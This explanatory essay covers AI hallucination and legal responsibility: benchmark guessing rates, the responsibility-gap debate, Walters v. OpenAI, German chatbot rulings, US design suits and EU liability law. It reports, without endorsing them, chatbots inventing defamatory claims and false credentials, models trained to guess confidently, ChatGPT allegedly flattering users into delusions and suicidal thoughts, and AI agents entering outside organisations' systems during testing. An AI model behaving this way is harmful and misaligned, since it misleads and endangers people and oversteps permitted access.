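On this account, finished models hallucinate largely because of what people chose to reward. That spreads responsibility across everyone who designs or cites a benchmark, which is convenient for developers such as OpenAI, where three of the paper's four authors worked. But a company under commercial pressure to top the rankings still decides how to train its models.

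Kalai and colleagues attribute some false answers mainly to a poor model, which makes them approximation or estimation errors. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

### How often leading models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often a model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial one or none, on the factual questions it failed to answer correctly. In October 2026 this rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. It was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to the firm's article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* from the same month. In November, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. This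 is not the share of all its answers that were false, because the calculation leaves out every question it got right.

With a spread this wide, a developer can hardly say that it is statistically unavoidable for a leading model to guess half the time. But a low rate doesn't prove knowledge, because a model can also lower its rate by answering fewer questions, and one that declined every question would score 0%. In September, the very small MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%.

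The firm's net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, helps to distinguish caution from ignorance. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48. Together with their guessing rates, these scores imply that out of 100 questions Carbon got about 59 right and 5 wrong, and Opus about 65 right and 17 wrong. The two models may simply know different things, but the figures resemble those for the cancer detector's two thresholds, with Opus giving a few more right answers and many more wrong ones. Opus might be the better choice for a trivia quiz, and Carbon is probably the better choice for questions about drug doses.

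### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some errors remain no matter how careful people are. Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) argues that it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible for the harms these errors cause.

Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. The owner of a candle who burns the house down while using it normally is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that keeps learning after it is sold fits neither case. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. And because the lift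 learns by trial and error, it cannot learn without making some errors.

The argument is much weaker for a model that stops learning before anyone uses it. Another of Matthias's examples is a lung cancer detector for rural areas without an experienced pathologist, which need not keep learning once it is in use. Its builders accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. Matthias says that the programmer chose correctly and so cannot justly be held responsible for the false alarms. That may be a good reason not to blame the programmer, but accepting more false alarms was still a choice, and a patient who has had one is entitled to hear the reason for it.

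Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together, and counts both being able to explain oneself and being open to blame as forms of responsibility. Separating accountability from blameworthiness closes much of the gap. The lift company's lack of control is a reason not to blame it for the half hour, but the company can still explain how it tested the lift and why no alarm went off.

Kroll replies that the decisions around a system can be clear even when its workings are obscure. Somebody judged the system fit for its purpose and had reasons for that judgment. An investigator can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected, and how they knew the system met the requirements in practice. Calling the effects unforeseeable "pre-apologizes for that system's failures". Doctors have to meet a standard of care even though they cannot foresee every outcome.

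Leveson and Turner's view that there is always another bug fits the record better than Kroll's overstated claim that the presence of defects in software "is a choice, not an inevitability". Developers also do not choose the irreducible error for a given set of inputs.

An open record also does not guarantee that anyone will be held accountable. *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) describes how the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after a software routine that served no purpose in flight crashed and set off a chain of failures. The inquiry found that nobody had fully analysed the decision to leave the routine running. It spread responsibility across programmers, designers, testers and managers, and no person or team was held directly responsible, although Kroll adds that the European Space Agency as a whole certainly was.

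### Does a known error rate make someone answerable?

Kroll's side can also argue from a published error rate. A hospital that uses the illustrative detector on 10,000 patients can expect about 600 errors, even though it can't predict which patients they will affect. Matthias rejects this argument in a footnote. He argues that the fact that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance is "not a guarantee against errors", and so doesn't help settle who is responsible.

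Nobody could have predicted the detector's error on a particular patient, but its error rate still describes the likely consequences of using it. A bus company can't know which of its buses will break down this winter, but it knows that some will, so stranded passengers may fairly ask what it had arranged for them. Similarly, somebody can answer for deploying the detector, for choosing its threshold, and for what the hospital offers patients the detector fails, such as a second examination or compensation.

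Matthias comes close to accepting this elsewhere in his notes. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without a proper warning, and says of the cancer detector that "society as a whole" decides to use a risky technology. In practice, an identifiable hospital or health ministry with a budget makes that decision.

The argument has to cover error rates that nobody measured, or firms would gain by not measuring them. A hospital that never checked how well its detector works on dark skin might honestly say it did not know of a problem. Whether the hospital was negligent depends on whether a reasonable hospital would have checked.

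Someone can foresee an error without being negligent. In Feinberg's terms, a known error rate helps to show that the harm was of a kind the act made likely, but the act must also have been faulty. Suppose Matthias's rural clinic uses the illustrative detector at the lower threshold. It misses 150 cancers and finds 1,850, many of which would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Suppose too that the clinic compared the detector with the alternatives, tested it on local patients, chose the threshold with care and told people about the risk. When a patient whose cancer was missed comes back with advanced disease, the clinic owes her an explanation and can give a good one, but there may be nobody to blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that a responsibility gap is not necessarily a problem, and it is hard to see what blaming someone would add in a case like this.

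The patient may still need money for her treatment. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability here, because it would move the cost of "bad luck" from victims to those best placed to prevent the harm. The clinic would then pay for an error it foresaw but could not have avoided. It might reasonably object that a clinic with no detector would have missed her cancer and paid nothing.

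## How do courts and legislators treat the plea that AI errors cannot be avoided?

The plea that AI errors cannot be avoided matters in court only where liability depends on fault, as it does in negligence cases but not under strict liability. The rulings so far seem to conflict, partly because the claimants asked for different things.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*, ChatGPT first responded that it could not open the link he had provided. Riehl kept asking, and it produced a fabricated summary in which the radio host Mark Walters had defrauded the foundation and embezzled its money. Riehl established within about an hour and a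 half that the summary was false and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, for defamation.

On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She gave three grounds, any of which would have been enough:

- No reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the output for fact. He knew that ChatGPT invents things and had seen its warnings.
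- OpenAI was not at fault. It had not been negligent, nor had it acted with "actual malice", which a public figure like Walters must prove. That means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is true.
- Walters admitted that he had suffered no loss.

The second ground bears on the bugs barrier. Walters's lawyer argued that "a prudent man would take care not to unleash" a system that makes up false statements about people. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, quotes Cason's answer that no court had found a publisher negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". She wrote that the lawyer's rule would be strict liability, because OpenAI would have to pay for any false output "no matter the care it took".

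Part of the judge's reasoning resembles the excuse Nissenbaum described, since the judge treated errors that every developer expects as nobody's fault. Newspaper editors also know they will print some mistakes, and that alone does not make the newspaper negligent. But editors can check a claim before printing it, whereas nobody at OpenAI sees an answer before the user does. The company has to take any care earlier, when it builds and tests the system.

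Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that Judge Cason credited OpenAI with going to great lengths to reduce hallucinations and with disclosing them extensively. An expert for OpenAI called its efforts industry-leading. Walters did not try to rebut this, and he offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done.

The judgment departs from the bugs barrier because Cason asked for a standard of care, which Nissenbaum thought software lacked. Walters did not offer one. A better-prepared claimant might have asked whether OpenAI had trained its models to guess, or how often competing models invented facts. The ruling does not excuse every hallucination, but it leaves the injured person to show what proper care would have required. Under Nissenbaum's presumption, OpenAI would have had to show that it had taken care. It might still have won, because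 it had an expert and Walters did not.

Goldman sees a problem with relying on industry practice. As the dominant firm, OpenAI "essentially sets its own industry standard", so it will probably always meet that standard, while smaller firms without its resources may not. A claimant could argue that the whole industry should have adopted a newer technique that works better, but this would require experts whom few people slandered by a chatbot can afford.

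OpenAI's warnings helped it in two ways. They gave Riehl a reason to disbelieve the output, and they were evidence that the company had taken care. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) quotes Walters's objection that the company was "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who admits that a story may be untrue and tells it anyway. A commentary from the think tank AEI argues instead that the outcome encourages companies to disclose their products' problems. It may well do so, but the warnings protected Walters only because Riehl heeded them, and warnings go to the user, while the person whose reputation is at risk is usually someone else.

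A July 2026 review on the media-law blog Inforrm calls the outcome hard to dispute on its facts but doubts how widely it applies, because those facts involved one sceptical reader who saw the claim and did not pass it on. Courts have yet to decide what happens when readers rely on a false answer or newspapers repeat it. As people trust chatbots more, it may also become harder to argue that a reasonable user would not have believed one. In England, a claimant on the same facts might fail for another reason, because the Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm to reputation.

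### German courts and false AI answers

German courts ruled against companies in two cases in May 2026. The first concerned Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment business whose managing directors are known on television as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. When someone asked the chatbot on the company's website whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, it said yes and offered an appointment. In reply to further questions, it gave the two men specialist titles that do not exist. A consumer organisation sued, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop making the claims. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer advice body, has published the judgment.

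Aesthetify had called the answers a regrettable technical oversight. In court it argued that the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities, so its answers did not result from any human decision. It added that nobody could tell whether the error came from the wording of the question, the training data, missing safeguards or some combination of them. Cooper and colleagues expected "bugs" to create this confusion about what anyone is accountable for.

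The judges did not need to clear it up. They regarded the chatbot as a technical tool that the company had chosen to put on the website and could control, even if its inner workings were opaque. Their evidence was that, after the complaint, the company had the chatbot instructed to answer neutrally about specialist titles and added a filter to block the word.

Fixing an error after a complaint does not prove that anyone could have predicted it. The judges' main argument did not depend on whether the error was predictable, but they added that Aesthetify would also have failed a test of reasonable care. They reasoned that people choosing a cosmetic surgeon are bound to ask about qualifications, and that a conscientious business would have realised the chatbot might hallucinate the answer. This reasoning covers only obvious questions, and the court left open what should happen when a user provokes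 a false answer with a loaded question. The filter also has a drawback, since it presumably stops the chatbot from using the word "specialist" even for doctors who hold the title.

Two weeks later, in LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction against Google. Its AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results, had linked a publishing house to scams and to companies it had no connection with. The first source cited for these claims did not mention the publisher. The court treated the summary as Google's own statement because the system had combined material from several pages into claims that none of those pages made.

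Google argued that users know AI output needs checking and can follow the links. The Munich judges replied that a false statement is still actionable even if readers could check it, and that a summary everyone had to verify would be of little use. Google also said at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but did not substantiate this. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had earlier ruled that search engines have no general duty to check the pages they list, because people could not sensibly use the internet without search engines. The Munich judges saw no such need for AI summaries. On this reasoning, a company that wants leniency has to show both that errors are hard to prevent and that people need its service.

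*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) lists related rulings from Frankfurt and Hamburg and describes the whole line of decisions as a convergence. So far it includes only lower courts. The Hamm judges allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that Google will contest the Munich decision.

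These rulings conflict with *Walters* less than they seem to. The German claimants wanted orders forbidding repetition, which German courts can grant without finding fault. Damages for a wrong of this kind normally require intent or negligence, so a company facing such a claim could still plead that it had taken every reasonable precaution. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts are "effectively" holding companies strictly liable for what their chatbots say. That fairly describes the injunctions, but not yet compensation. Even an injunction may allow the plea, because the Hamm order provides for fines of up to €250,000 only for culpable breaches. If the chatbot invents another title despite the filter, the company can try to argue that it was not to blame.

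### American cases still in progress

In July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to proceed with a defamation suit against Google over its former chatbot, Bard, without deciding the merits of the case. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), Starbuck alleges that Bard spread false accusations of sexual assault. He blames bias that he says Google deliberately built into the model against him, not a bug, and his source for this is the chatbot itself. The judge called the theory sensational but would not dismiss it before the parties had exchanged evidence.

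Other claimants challenge a chatbot's design instead of a particular statement. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. The claimants say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicidal thoughts because OpenAI had designed it to please its users. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes the obstacles to such claims. Product liability covers products, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service. Claimants may also have to identify a feasible safer design, which is hard when nobody can trace an answer to a particular piece of programming. In an earlier case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the court accepted that a chatbot was a product because the complaint concerned its design features.

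The article concludes that "We couldn't have known" is no longer a winnable argument. That is premature, because the claimants have so far only alleged that the harm was foreseeable. But a complaint about design suits machine learning better than a complaint about one answer, because a developer who cannot explain a single output may still be able to test which of two versions of a model encourages delusions more often.

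California's AB 316, passed in 2025, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". DLA Piper notes that defendants may still present evidence about whether the harm was foreseeable. Companies therefore cannot use the computer as a scapegoat, but they can still argue that nobody could have anticipated the error.

### The European Union's product liability rules

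European product liability law already holds manufacturers liable without requiring fault. The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* dates the rules to 1985 and the latest update to 2024. The update, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must have it in their national law by then. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it online. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

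Only human beings can claim under the directive, and only for certain damage: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. Injury to reputation is not covered, so the directive would not have helped Walters or the Munich publisher. Discrimination and invasion of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves either.

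A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The maker of a cancer detector might argue that some errors are inevitable, that it promised 94% accuracy and nobody was entitled to more, and that a cancer missed within that margin is therefore not a defect. The patient could reply that courts must take into account any failure by a product whose very purpose is to prevent damage. That provision plainly covers a smoke alarm, but courts will have to decide whether it makes every missed cancer a defect. If it does not, strict liability will protect patients much less.

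The directive makes a defect easier to prove. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must then presume a defect if

- the manufacturer fails to disclose it;
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions. They are similar to Nissenbaum's, except that the claimant must first make out a case.

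Manufacturers also escape liability if they prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under their control. The developer of a language model might use this defence to argue that an error was unavoidable because no known test would have revealed how the model would respond to one unusual request.

The defence is narrower than the plea, however. It depends on the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, not just the company's own, and the period for judging that knowledge continues while the company keeps updating the model. It also excuses only defects that nobody could discover, so a known defect that nobody could remove falls outside it. A developer that warns users about hallucinations would struggle to argue that they were undiscoverable, so the warnings that helped OpenAI in Georgia could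 count against a company here. Much will depend on whether courts treat the defect as the general tendency to invent facts or as the particular failure. Member states may also keep existing rules that deny the defence, and may introduce new ones for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies it.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people whose claims fall outside product liability. The Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Claimants would still have had to show fault, but courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the fault had caused the harmful output.

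*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament argued on 22 October 2026 over reviving such rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called their withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative and that "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages". Arba Kokalari of the centre-right answered that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, already provides a full rulebook.

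The new product liability directive already applies if defective AI software injures someone at home, so the phone charger is a poor example of what is missing. The gap is clearer for harm done before a product goes on sale. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the renewed debate to incidents in which AI agents got into outside organisations' systems during testing. A model under test may not be on the market yet, and organisations cannot claim under the directive anyway. Van Sparrentak wants a law that covers testing and development.

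The AI Act does not fill this gap with compensation. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them. In Bovens's terms, the Commission is a forum with real powers, which private claimants seldom have. But the act offers people harmed by an AI system only the chance to complain to a regulator, as the judges noted in LG München I.

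### Is strict liability the answer?

Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability, and an invented example shows what it adds to negligence. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 harmful errors a year, each costing somebody $10,000, and a $300,000 safeguard would prevent 40 of them. The safeguard would prevent $400,000 of harm, so a court would probably find a company negligent for omitting it, and a sensible company would buy it under either rule. The other 60 errors would still cost $600,000, and strict liability would shift that cost from the victims to the company.

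The liability rule also affects whether the chatbot stays in use. If it is worth only $800,000 a year to everyone who benefits from it, it does more harm than good, because the safeguard and the remaining errors together cost $900,000. Under negligence, a company that earns $700,000 from the chatbot would still keep it running, because the company pays only for the safeguard. Strict liability would give the company a reason to shut it down or look for a cheaper way to prevent the last 60 errors.

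David's objection to strict liability, in *Opening the sources of accountability*, is clearer if the chatbot is worth $2 million but the company still earns only $700,000. Strict liability then turns a useful product into a loss, and the company will withdraw it unless it can raise its prices. Medical software may often be like this, because much of its value goes to patients. David would have courts assign liability case by case, after the event. *Walters* shows that claimants may then need expert evidence about a technology that the defendant knows far better. The EU directive meets one of David's concerns by exempting free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

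The company that pays for an error is not always the one best able to prevent it. Aesthetify had hired another firm to build its chatbot but was still held responsible for it. It could order a filter, but a business of that kind cannot retrain a language model. In such a case, strict liability affects the developer only if the business can recover its costs from the developer, which a contract may prevent.

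Strict liability also weakens the incentive to find out what went wrong, because victims can win without explaining the error. The Hamm judges did not have to find fault, and they ruled without establishing why the chatbot had invented the titles. The EU directive is better in this respect, because a claimant still has to prove a defect and can request records that might reveal one. But a company that does not want to disclose its records can settle first, as happened with the Therac-25. A regulator that can demand an explanation regardless of any settlement would prevent this.
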